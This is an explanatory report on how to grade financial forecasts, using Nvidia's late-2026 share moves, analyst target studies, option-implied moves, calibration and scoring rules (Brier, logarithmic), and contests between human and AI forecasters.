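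Nvidia's shares had lost their gain by Wednesday's close. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost only 0.23% that day, and *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), a German market report, said in its headline that Nvidia's shares fell although its results had impressed. Researchers usually subtract the market's change from the change in a company's share price to isolate the effect of news about the company. Here this removes very little of the fall, and it can't show how much of the rest came from Jones's statement, the investigation or investors reconsidering the results.

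The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, was conducting the investigation. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported on Tuesday that the SEC was looking into Nvidia, without saying why. On Friday Reuters reported that enforcement staff were examining "potential accounting issues". Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*, noted that an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing and that many end without any action. The investigation could still affect how the earnings forecasts are judged, because if Nvidia ever had to restate its accounts, the profit they were compared with would change.

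On Monday the board reversed itself and reinstated Huang, and the shares rose by almost a third (24/7 Wall St., *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23*, 2026). Hong's headline, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026), attributes the whole gain to one man. But the board also said that US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk, which may have eased fears about the government's attitude to the company. The gain was also nearly twice what was needed to undo Friday's fall, even though the SEC investigation was still open. Each day's headline probably doesn't account for that day's change in the share price.

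A forecast that the shares would rise after the results was right on Tuesday evening and wrong on Wednesday afternoon. At Friday's close the shares were 19% below their price before the results, and at Monday's they were about 6% above it. If the log entry specifies the next trading day's close, there is no argument about which price to use, though the forecaster can still get credit or blame for the effects of news that nobody was forecasting.

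### How often analysts' price targets come true

Analysts often set a price target by multiplying the earnings per share they expect by the price-to-earnings multiple they think investors will pay. Even if the earnings forecast is exact, the target will be wrong if investors pay a different multiple.

Before Nvidia's August 2026 report, Matt Bryson of the investment firm Wedbush expected the company to beat forecasts for revenue and profit. His twelve-month target of $330 implied a 55% rise from the share price of $213.05. Bryson was right about the quarter, and the shares jumped the next day, but three months later they were at $164.50 and would have had to double to reach his target. The target can't be judged until the twelve months are up, but so far the accurate profit forecast has been little help in predicting the share price.

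The main US study of such targets is *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?* (Bradshaw, Brown and Huang, 2013), which compares twelve-month targets issued from 2000 to 2009 with the shares' later prices. The targets implied returns that were on average 15 percentage points higher than the actual returns. The absolute error, which ignores whether the target was too high or too low, averaged 45%. Only 38% of the targets were met at the end of the twelve months, although the price reached 64% of them at some time during the year.

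That decade included two crashes, so some overestimation was likely. But the errors were similar elsewhere. In *Target Price Accuracy*, Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker studied 16 countries from 2002 to 2009 and found an average absolute error of 44.7%, ranging from 37.3% in Japan to 58.2% in Denmark. Share prices reached the target at some point within the year in 59.1% of cases.

Patricia Dechow and Haifeng You examined the consensus target, the average of analysts' recent price targets for a company, in US data from April 1999 to December 2011. In *Why Analysts Miss Targets?*, a summary of a draft of their paper, LeCompte reports that the consensus implied an average return of 22.7% a year, but the shares returned 9.3%. The implied return peaked at 42.6% in 2000, as the dot-com boom was ending.

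An investor could correct for general optimism by subtracting 13 points from every target and buying the shares that still looked best, but only if the targets ranked the shares correctly. Dechow and You's data offer little support for that. Among shares with positive implied returns, the top fifth had an average implied return of 60%, but actual returns differed little between shares with high and low implied returns. After adjusting for several known influences on returns, such as company size, Dechow and You did find a modest advantage for highly ranked shares. It was 0.58% a month before trading costs, and larger for shares that few people traded. An investor in Nvidia, one of the most heavily traded companies in the world, should expect a smaller advantage.

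Other studies give different hit rates, partly because they cover different years and markets. Hashim and Strong list several in *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?* The rate was 54.3% for star US analysts' targets from 1997 to 1999, 56.5% for German shares from 2002 to 2004, and 33.1% for Milan-listed companies from 2000 to 2006. Yet Bilinski and colleagues reported 54.0% for Italian companies over a period that mostly overlaps with the Milan one. A claim that "analysts hit 60% of their targets" therefore means very little without the period, the country and the definition of a hit.

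Hashim and Strong also tested whether analysts do better when they publish a best case and a worst case alongside the target. They matched US reports from 2008 and 2009 that included these scenarios with similar reports that didn't, and estimated that the error in the targets would have been 23.7% higher without the scenarios. Perhaps working through a bad outcome makes analysts more careful. But the sample comes from the financial crisis, when imagining a worst case was unusually valuable.

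### What a forecaster with no skill would achieve

A hit rate of 64% should be compared with the hit rate of targets set without any knowledge of the company. Suppose a share has an annual volatility of 45%, a plausible figure for a large, fast-growing technology company. This means that the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of its price is 0.45. Suppose also that the logarithm of the price has no drift, so it is equally likely to rise or fall, and that someone sets a target 25% above today's price.

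The normal distribution gives the chance that the price is above the target after a year. A rise of 25% is a logarithmic change of ln(1.25) = 0.223, which is 0.223 / 0.45 = 0.496 standard deviations. A normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than that 31% of the time.

The price can also touch the target during the year and fall back. The chance of that follows from an argument called the reflection principle:

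1. Any price that ends the year above the target must have touched it on the way.
2. Consider all the possible paths that touch the target, and stop each one at the moment it first does so.
3. With no drift, the price is then equally likely to end the year above the target or below it. Each path that goes on to finish above has a mirror image, with every later change reversed, that finishes below.
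4. So half of the paths that touch the target end above it, and the chance of touching is twice the chance of ending above, or 2 × 31% = 62%.

A forecaster with no skill would thus meet 31% of such targets at the end of the year and 62% at some time during it. Analysts in the US study met 38% and 64%. These results aren't evidence of much skill, although the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the analysts' targets were not all 25% above the price and the shares were not all equally volatile.

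Assuming no drift means that the price is as likely to fall as to rise. The average return is still positive, because a share can more than double but can't lose more than 100%. At 45% volatility the average return is about 11%, close to the 9.3% that shares returned in Dechow and You's sample. With a drift of 8% a year in the logarithm of the price, the chance of ending above the target rises to 38% and the chance of touching it to 67%.

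The calculation also assumes that prices move smoothly and that the grader watches them continuously. Real prices jump, such as overnight after earnings, and many graders check only the daily close. They miss a price that touches the target for a few minutes and falls back before the close, so the true benchmark for touching is slightly lower.

The benchmark depends heavily on volatility and the size of the predicted rise. Each cell in the table gives the chance that the share price ends the year above the target, followed by the chance that it touches the target during the year.

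| Target above today's price | 30% volatility | 45% volatility | 60% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% / 75% | 42% / 83% | 44% / 87% |
| 25% | 23% / 46% | 31% / 62% | 35% / 71% |
| 50% | 9% / 18% | 18% / 37% | 25% / 50% |

An analyst who sets modest targets for volatile shares can therefore have a touch rate above 80% without any skill, while one who sets targets 50% above the price of less volatile shares would deserve credit for a rate of 30%. If we again assume 45% volatility, Bryson's $330 target for Nvidia had about a 17% chance of being met by luck at the end of a year and about a 33% chance of being met at some point during the year.

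The same assumptions also explain most of the errors. For a target 25% above the current price, the expected absolute error is 43% of the starting price. The two large studies found 45% and 44.7%. Most of that error comes from ordinary volatility, which no analyst could have removed. Someone who predicted no change in the price would have an expected error of 38%, so the target's optimism adds only about five points.

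Bilinski and colleagues found that analysts' average error was moderately smaller than that of a simple rule, which predicted that each share would repeat its return of the previous year. This is a weak test. If one year's return doesn't help predict the next, a forecast that repeats last year's return is affected by two years of random variation, and its typical error is about 41% larger than that of a forecast of no change (the square root of two is 1.41). Analysts could therefore beat the rule and still be less accurate than a forecast that the price will stay the same. They also beat a rule based on the previous year's return on the whole market, which is a better test, so their targets may contain some information.

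### Buy, hold and sell

Ratings are harder to grade than price targets. Some brokers use "buy" to mean that a share will rise, and others to mean that it will rise more than the market or its sector. Many give no deadline. If a share with a buy rating gains 10% in a year when the market gains 20%, the analyst is right by the first definition and wrong by the second. The second is the better test of skill, because most shares rise when the market does.

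Analysts also use the scale unevenly. In recent years, more than half of the ratings on S&P 500 companies have been buys, and only about one in twenty has been a sell. A hold may therefore be a polite warning, and a change in rating is usually more informative than the rating itself.

In *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?* (2001), Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy, Maureen McNichols and Brett Trueman tested whether investors could profit from analysts' ratings. They sorted US shares from 1986 to 1996 into portfolios by average rating and updated the portfolios daily. The best-rated shares returned about 4% a year more than expected for their risk, so the ratings contained information. But keeping up with analysts' changes required so much trading that there was no reliable profit after costs.

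The strongest recommendations can come with the least accurate price targets. In the study of Milan-listed companies that Hashim and Strong cite, the average error was 37% for shares rated "strong buy", 21% for "buy" and 10% for "hold". A strong buy usually comes with a target far above the current price, so the target misses by a lot if the price doesn't move. The larger errors therefore don't show that analysts know less about the companies they like best.

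### Strategists' targets for the S&P 500

A market index is less volatile than a single company, so forecasts of it should miss by less. The table compares strategists' year-end targets with the results. Each target is the approximate average of those published around the start of the year, rounded to the nearest 50 points because surveys differ by a few percent.

| Year | Average target | Predicted change | Year-end index | Actual change | Target minus result |
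|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,300 | +2% | 3,756 | +16% | −12% |
| 2021 | 4,050 | +8% | 4,766 | +27% | −15% |
| 2022 | 4,900 | +3% | 3,840 | −19% | +28% |
| 2023 | 4,050 | +5% | 4,770 | +24% | −15% |
| 2024 | 4,900 | +3% | 5,882 | +23% | −17% |
| 2025 | 6,600 | +12% | 6,846 | +16% | −4% |

The strategists' forecasts missed by about 15% on average, ignoring the direction of the error. They did better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by about 19%, but no better than a rule that the index will rise 8% every year, which also missed by about 15%. That 8% is roughly the index's long-run average rise without dividends. Six years are too few to rank the strategists against the rule, and the rule benefits from hindsight because these were mostly good years.

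The average target always implied a rise of between 2% and 12%, but the actual change was never in that range. A forecaster who has to name one number, and can't predict whether the year will be good or bad, should still choose something near the middle, even though most years end far from it. The mistake is giving the number without a range, which leads readers to expect a moderate year when moderate years are uncommon.

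For 2026 most strategists' targets were between 7,100 and 8,100, with an average of about 7,550, or 10% above the close of 2025. The index passed that average four months before the end of the year, closing at 7,730.99 on August 27, according to Xinhua. By November 18 it had fallen back to 7,323.63, up 7% for the year. At normal market volatility, it then had roughly one chance in three of ending the year above 7,550. Its swings since have been unusually large. It was up nearly 5% by noon on the day of Huang's return, according to Hong, and two days later it recovered most of a steep early loss, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

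The year also shows how far profits and prices can diverge. Strategists and analysts greatly underestimated 2026 earnings, and someone who had known the true figure in January would surely have expected a spectacular year for shares. At the end of 2025 the index stood at 22.0 times the EPS that analysts expected for the following year ($311.30). On November 18, 2026 it stood at 17.1 times the EPS expected for 2027, using the early December estimate of $427.70. The change in the index is the product of the two changes:

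1.37 (expected earnings) × 0.78 (multiple) = 1.07

Expected earnings rose 37%, but the price investors paid for each dollar of expected earnings fell 22%, so the index rose only 7%. Higher interest rates may partly explain the lower price, because they make distant profits less valuable today. In mid-November traders saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise rates in December. Investors may also have doubted that profits boosted by AI spending and one-time investment gains would last.

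### The move that option prices imply

Options provide a benchmark for the days around an earnings report, when a yearly volatility figure is little help. A call is an option to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put is an option to sell one at the strike. Someone who buys both at the same strike owns a straddle, which pays off if the share price moves far enough in either direction.

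Shortly before Nvidia's November 2026 report, its shares traded at $153.01. Suppose that a call and a put with a strike of $153 cost $6.50 each and expired that Friday. Buying both, known as a straddle, would cost $13, or 8.5% of the share price. At expiry the straddle would pay the difference between the share price and $153, so the buyer would make money only if the shares were below $140 or above $166. If the straddle is fairly priced, its cost equals its average payoff, which is why traders read 8.5% as the expected move. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour*, gave estimates of the expected move from 7% to 8.5% for that report.

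Readers often take the implied move as a limit that the share price will probably stay within. It is an average, and larger moves are common. If changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute change is

σ × √(2/π) = 0.798 σ

An expected move of 8.5% thus corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.5% / 0.798, or 10.7%. A normal variable has a 42% chance of being more than 0.798 standard deviations from its mean, so this is the chance of a move larger than 8.5%. The chance of a move larger than 17%, twice the expected size, is about 11%.

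Some brokers instead quote the standard deviation as the "expected move". If 8.5% were the standard deviation, the chance of a larger move would be 32%, and the average move would be 6.8%. A grader has to know which definition a forecaster is using before saying that a share moved "more than options implied".

Actual reactions to earnings are not quite normally distributed either, since most are small and a few are huge. The average move after the 14 Nvidia reports from May 2023 to August 2026 was 6.5%, and five of the moves (36%) were larger.

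The price of a straddle also covers everything else that happens before it expires. Nvidia's results moved the shares by perhaps 2% or 3%. But by Friday, when the straddle in the example expired, the SEC news had driven them down to $125.53, and the put alone would have been worth $27.47. The buyer would have more than doubled the $13 paid, mostly for reasons unrelated to revenue or guidance. For the same reason, an estimate of the earnings move based on options that expire a month after a report will be too large unless the trader subtracts the movement expected on ordinary days.

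Option prices have often implied a larger move in Nvidia's shares after its results than actually followed. Press reports put the implied move at about 6% before the August 2025 results, and the shares moved 0.8%. They put it at about 7% before the November 2025 results, and the shares moved 3.2%. Phillips calculated that the shares moved an average of 4.0% after the eight reports before November 2026, half of what some traders were expecting after that month's report.

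That comparison makes the options look more overpriced than they were. The eight reports don't include February 2024, when options implied a move of about 11% and the shares rose 16%, or May 2023, when the shares rose 24%. Sellers of options have to charge for moves like those even if they happen only once in several years. It was also reasonable for options to cost more than usual in November 2026, because the call could bring news about who would run the company as well as the results.

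Options are not generally too expensive before earnings either. Chao Gao, Yuhang Xing and Xiaoyan Zhang studied thousands of US companies in *Anticipating Uncertainty* (2018), and found that straddles bought just before an earnings report and sold just after made money on average, while straddles held at other times lost money. The gains were largest for small companies with few analysts, where traders seem to have underestimated how much the results could change the price. Nvidia is large and followed by many analysts, so its options may well be a little expensive even if those of a typical company are cheap.

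An implied move gives no direction because the prices of calls and puts are tied to the current share price. Buying a call and selling a put at the same strike has the same result at expiry as buying the share and paying the strike then. Ignoring dividends, the two positions must therefore cost the same:

call price − put price = share price − strike discounted for interest

The equation does not depend on whether traders expect the shares to rise. If most of them became optimistic, their buying would raise the share price, and the prices of calls and puts would adjust to it. Puts with strikes far below the share price often cost more than calls with strikes equally far above it. That may mean traders fear a crash more than they hope for a jump, but many buyers of those puts already own the shares and will pay extra to insure them.

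The implied move is still a useful base rate for judging a call. Using the standard deviation of 10.7%, a prediction before the November report that Nvidia would move by at least 10% had about a 35% chance of coming true, and a prediction that it would rise by at least 10% had about a 17% chance. A commentator who said only that the shares would "move big" was therefore making a much easier forecast than one who said they would soar. A forecast that they would rise at all had close to an even chance of being right.

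## Checking whether a forecaster's confidence is justified

A market commentator makes ten calls, gives each of them a 90% chance, and gets six right. Calls at 90% should come true nine times in ten. If each call really had a 90% chance and the calls were independent, the chance of getting six or fewer right would be only 1.3%.

Bad luck could still explain this record. Someone who searches the records of a hundred well-calibrated commentators for the worst should expect to find about one this bad. If all ten calls depended on the same boom in chip sales, a single surprise could have made four of them wrong. But overconfidence is the more likely explanation if the commentator was chosen in advance and the calls concerned unrelated events.

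### Grouping calls by stated probability

With a longer record, a grader can group calls by stated probability and compare each group's stated probability with its hit rate. The table shows an invented forecaster's 1,000 calls on whether companies would beat the EPS consensus.

| Stated chance of a beat | Calls | Came true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 80% |
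| 95% | 300 | 260 | 87% |

The hit rate rises with the stated probability, so this forecaster can tell stronger companies from weaker ones. But the forecaster exaggerates the differences between them. Calls at 95% failed 13% of the time instead of 5%, and companies given a 60% chance succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A 20% chance of a miss or a tie is the same forecast as an 80% chance of a beat, so every call in a log should be worded the same way. The grader also has to choose how to group calls by stated probability. Wide groups can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow ones may contain too few calls to be informative. *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts* avoids this choice by fitting a smooth curve to stated probabilities and outcomes, and finds strong evidence of miscalibration in professional forecasts of recessions and inflation.

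Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Of the 1,000 companies in the table, 800 beat the consensus, so a forecaster who gave every company an 80% chance of doing so would have been perfectly calibrated without helping a client choose between any two of them.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to tell cases apart in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

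Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. For the commentator's ten calls it is

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

Someone with no knowledge of the subject could have said 50% every time and scored 0.25, which is better than the commentator's score. If the commentator had made the same ten calls with 60% confidence in each, the score would have been 0.24.

Squaring the difference between the forecast p and the outcome o encourages forecasters to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A score based on the absolute difference between p and o would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believed the chance was 70% could expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

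The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. If group k contains n calls with stated probability p and hit rate h, and H is the hit rate for all N calls, then

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration = (1/N) × Σ n(p − h)²
- resolution = (1/N) × Σ n(h − H)²
- uncertainty = H(1 − H)

Calibration here measures error, so a smaller figure is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' hit rates differ from the overall rate, and a larger figure is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happened, which the forecaster doesn't control. The split is exact when all the calls in a group have the same stated probability.

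For the 1,000 calls in the table, the formula gives

0.0041 − 0.0033 + 0.1600 = 0.1608

Someone who knew only the base rate and always said 80% would have scored 0.1600. The forecaster knew something about the companies but scored slightly worse, because exaggerating the differences between them added more error than that knowledge removed. Stating 70%, 80% and 87% would have lowered the score to 0.1567 without any further research.

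Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores from different kinds of question aren't comparable. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.17 on EPS beats, which happen 78% of the time, and 0.25 on an event that happens half the time. A score of 0.20 would therefore be poor for predicting beats but very good for predicting whether Nvidia's shares will rise the day after its results. Some researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses that version, in which always saying 50% scores 0.5.

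The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The penalty for a failed call is 2.30 at 90% confidence, 4.61 at 99%, and infinite at 100%, after which the average stays infinite regardless of later successes. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.81, 0.98 and 1. The commentator's ten calls have a logarithmic score of 0.98, compared with 0.69 for always saying 50%.

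This score can be translated into betting returns. Suppose a prediction market priced "yes" at 60 cents for each of the commentator's ten events. The commentator started with $100 and bet the whole balance on each event in turn, putting 90% on "yes" and 10% on "no" to match the stated odds. Each success would multiply the money by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each failure by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. After six successes and four failures, $4.45 would be left.

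### Checking stated ranges

Forecasters often give a range for revenue or share prices. An 80% range should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, with roughly equal numbers of misses above and below it.

Many published ranges have no probability attached. In April 2013 Amit Daryanani of RBC Capital lowered a price target for Apple to $550 and added a downside scenario of $350 and an upside scenario of $700. In *About those new more flexible Apple price targets*, Elmer-DeWitt (2013) asked how anyone could call the analyst wrong if the price ended up between $350 and $700. Apple's shares were then at about $430. Assuming 30% volatility and no drift, the benchmark used earlier for price targets, they had only about a 70% chance of ending the year in that range. The price could easily have ended outside it, but without a stated probability nobody could say how surprising that would have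 been given Daryanani's forecast.

A forecaster can still pass the 80% test with ranges too wide to be useful. One remedy is to score each 80% range by adding its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If Apple had ended the year at $520, Daryanani's range would have scored 350 and a narrower range of $450 to $600 would have scored 150. At $400, Daryanani's range would still have scored 350, but the narrower one would have scored 650 (150 + 10 × 50).

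Nvidia's revenue landed within its guidance range in two of 19 quarters. Even if managers meant the range to hold only half the time, the chance of two or fewer hits would be about 1 in 2,700, assuming the quarters are independent. Sixteen of the 17 misses were above the range, so the main fault is that the midpoint is too low. Widening the range equally in both directions would be a clumsy way to correct that.

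Finance chiefs make the opposite mistake. Their midpoint is good, but their range is far too narrow. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 40 quarterly surveys of US financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The two figures form an 80% range.

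Only 36.3% of 13,346 such ranges contained the actual return. Even in the least volatile quarters, only 59% did. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of past returns spanned 42.2 points.

Only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to a survey usually replied, and those who did may have been unusually sure of themselves. Everyone who answered the same survey was also forecasting the same return, so the ten years of surveys contain only about ten separate tests. For example, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the 280 ranges in the early 2008 survey contained the return for the following year, which included the financial crisis.

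The follow-up added surveys up to 2017. Only 24.0% of the ranges since the third quarter of 2011 contained the actual return, which lowered the overall figure to 31.5%. Yet the executives were right on average, since they expected returns of about 5.0% a year and got 5.0%.

The narrowness of the ranges can fully explain why they missed so often. Actual returns had a standard deviation of 17.1 points, while the average range was 14.3 points wide, so it reached 7.15 points either side of its center. If returns are roughly normal, a range that reaches 0.42 standard deviations each way (7.15/17.1) will contain about 32% of them, almost exactly what Boutros and colleagues observed. The ranges would have to be three times as wide to contain 80%.

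The executives improved very little with experience. After a miss, they widened their next range by about 2 points on average. They added 3 points after their first miss and nothing by their ninth. Those who had been worst calibrated at the start adjusted least. Forecasters seem to learn little when they see only one outcome a year and get no score.

Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overconfident about the market, giving narrow ranges for the S&P 500, also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Their companies also invested and borrowed more, though the study can't establish that overconfidence was the cause. These findings are a reason to widen any range that managers give for their company's long-term plans.

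### Economists and analysts

Professional economists know that their forecasts will be compared with the outcome, but they are overconfident too, at least about the more distant future. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them to divide 100% among several ranges for growth and inflation. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy but correct 23% of the time, and that they were right only two-thirds of the time when they were 100% confident. Like the finance chiefs, they showed little sign of optimism, according to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a journal's summary of the research.

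*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reaches a milder conclusion about the same survey. The economist Marco Del Negro divided each squared forecast error by the variance that the forecaster's own probabilities implied. If forecasters judged their uncertainty correctly, these ratios would average one. For forecasts made between 1982 and 2022 that looked one to two years ahead, the average was between two and four. Those are ratios of variances, so the forecasters' ranges should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the average was below one, so the forecasters were more accurate than their probabilities implied. The longer-range result is fairly secure for economic growth, but chance could explain it for inflation.

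These two findings are hard to reconcile completely. Campbell and Moore's figures pool different horizons. Also, a forecaster who is only slightly off can still put most of the probability on the wrong range, which would count as a failure in one study and a small error in the other. Del Negro's approach is more useful for judging an earnings forecast because it separates the horizons. Economists, like the analysts who cover Nvidia, seem to be underconfident about the next few months and far too confident about the year after next.

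*Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) traces errors in the same survey to forecasters who trust their own information too much. Their forecasts can still be useful. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) finds that statistical models can often beat the economists' average accuracy but seldom match their record of avoiding very large errors.

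People who forecast share prices poorly also tend to be overconfident. Deaves, Lei and Schröder found in *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* that the weaker forecasters in a German stock-market panel made more extreme forecasts and gave ranges that missed more often. Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier study in which German forecasters became more overconfident after a success. The odds a commentator gives just after a famous correct call may therefore be their least reliable.

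Analysts who cover single companies look better, at least at judging risk. Since 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to publish an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case with each price target. Researchers measure the gap between them as a share of their midpoint. Bochkay and Joos (2017), in *Looking under the hood*, give an example with cases of $190 and $95:

(190 − 95) / 142.5 = 0.667

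Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016), in *Can analysts assess fundamental risk and valuation uncertainty?*, found that a wider gap between analysts' bull and bear cases predicted larger valuation errors in either direction. The analysts also had some idea of the direction. When one case was further from the central estimate than the other, later errors tended to be lopsided too. So the analysts could tell riskier companies from safer ones, which is evidence of resolution. These results don't show whether the analysts were well calibrated, because a bull case has no stated probability.

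Chen, Li and Yang (2025), in *Subjective Expectations for Variance and Skewness*, calculated implied probabilities for 1,537 companies from 2007 to 2016. They assumed that the price would end the year at either the bull or the bear case, and found the probability of each that makes the average price equal the analyst's target. If the target in the example were $150, the chance of the bull case would be (150 − 95) / (190 − 95), or 58%, and the shares' implied volatility would be 34%. Across the sample, the analysts' scenarios implied an average variance of 17.8%, close to the actual 18.6%. That is a volatility of 42% against an actual 43%, whereas the finance chiefs' figure was about a third of what it should have been.

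The close match depends on the assumption that prices always end at one of the two cases. If analysts instead mean the cases as 1-in-10 outcomes, like those in the finance chiefs' survey, the implied variance drops by about 40% and the analysts look overconfident. The more secure result is that the scenarios helped predict how much a share would move even after the researchers accounted for option prices. It is therefore worth asking for a bull and a bear case, and asking for the probability of each would make the answer testable.

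### Contests between people and machines

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts' confidence. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, mostly on politics and economics. According to the summary in *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more foxes. Hedgehogs did worse than guessing and were much more likely to call an event certain or impossible. Foxes did better than guessing and sometimes better than the rule.

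Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting contest that ran from 2011 to 2015. Its thousands of volunteers answered clearly worded forecasting questions and received regular scores, and some were trained in probability. Over three years, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The finance chiefs may have done far worse partly because they had none of this help, though stock returns are also harder to predict than many political events.

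Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with teams of AI systems since 2024. It calculates the gap from their logarithmic scores, so a lead of 20 points means that one team typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the other, for example 61% instead of 50%. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus put the probability of a result that clear between equally good teams at 0.00001. The professionals' lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a lead of 0.26 points, and two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

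The AI team consisted of the ten best systems. A team of all 274 lost by 12 points, so a buyer learns very little from knowing only that a forecast came from AI. Atanasov and colleagues found a similar pattern among people in the Good Judgment Project, where small groups of elite forecasters beat much larger groups of others.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete individually. An AI system came third in spring 2026, and AI systems took the top two places in the summer contest, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Each contest has only about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part in the ranking, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

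These contests offer little direct evidence about forecasts of earnings or share prices. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* lists the subjects of the team comparison as science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI "and more". Some questions may well have been about markets, but the headline results don't include a separate score for them. Astral Codex Ten's examples from the Cup are an election in Nepal and a US attack on Iran. An AI system can do well on such questions without beating a market price, which a forecaster of Nvidia's shares has to do.

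ForecastBench, another contest, shows how hard that is. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, and in July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced rough equality between them in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But some of the questions come from prediction markets, and *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems that rely on market prices will repeat the market's mistakes, and gives a question about the Federal Reserve on which superforecasters rightly ignored a market move. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and one question proves little, but the objection also applies to people. Someone who repeats market prices will look well calibrated, so the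 test should include the score that the price alone would have earned.

### When the caller gives no probability

Even people who choose a phrase together can mean very different odds by it. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

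A speaker's words are more informative when compared with one another. If a commentator has made forty calls with "will" and forty with "could", the grader can compute a hit rate for each word. If 65% of the "will" calls came true, a listener can treat the next "will" call as having a 65% chance of coming true.

When a forecaster gives no probability, the grader can also score the calls at several possible ones to see how much the choice matters. If the commentator with six hits in ten had only said "will", the Brier score would be 0.24 if that meant 60%, 0.25 at 70%, 0.28 at 80% and 0.33 at 90%. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the calls did worse than that if "will" meant more than 70%.

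The odds a forecaster accepts are better evidence of their confidence than what they say. Someone who pays 80 cents for a contract worth $1 if Nvidia beats the consensus presumably thinks a beat is at least 80% likely. If they refuse to pay 90 cents, their estimate is probably between 80% and 90%. This inference fails if the buyer is insuring another investment, enjoys gambling, or wants publicity. For example, a famous investor may be willing to lose $1,000 on a public bet that brings in 10,000 subscribers.

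The size of a bet reveals less than its odds. A standard rule for making money grow as fast as possible, the Kelly criterion, is to stake this fraction of one's wealth on a contract with price m and probability p:

fraction = (p − m) / (1 − m)

By this rule, someone who stakes 10% of their wealth at 60 cents would believe the chance is 64%. But many investors stake only half of what the rule allows, and for them the same bet would imply 68%. The grader would also need to know the bettor's total wealth. Eaton Vance's *Probabilities and Payoffs* explains that the size of an investment should reflect its risk as well as its expected advantage, and that trading costs depend on how easily one can buy and sell. Mauboussin and Callahan's *Confidence* (2024) adds that two investors can assign the same probability with different degrees of confidence, and may then invest different amounts.

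A large stake doesn't show that the investor thinks success is likely, because an option that pays ten times its cost is a good purchase even if it has only a 15% chance of paying off. Profits are also an unreliable measure of a forecaster's accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues point out that one large bet can account for much of a trader's gains or losses, whereas a single question can change an average Brier score only by a limited amount. They found that traders' earnings were less consistent from one season to the next than Brier scores.

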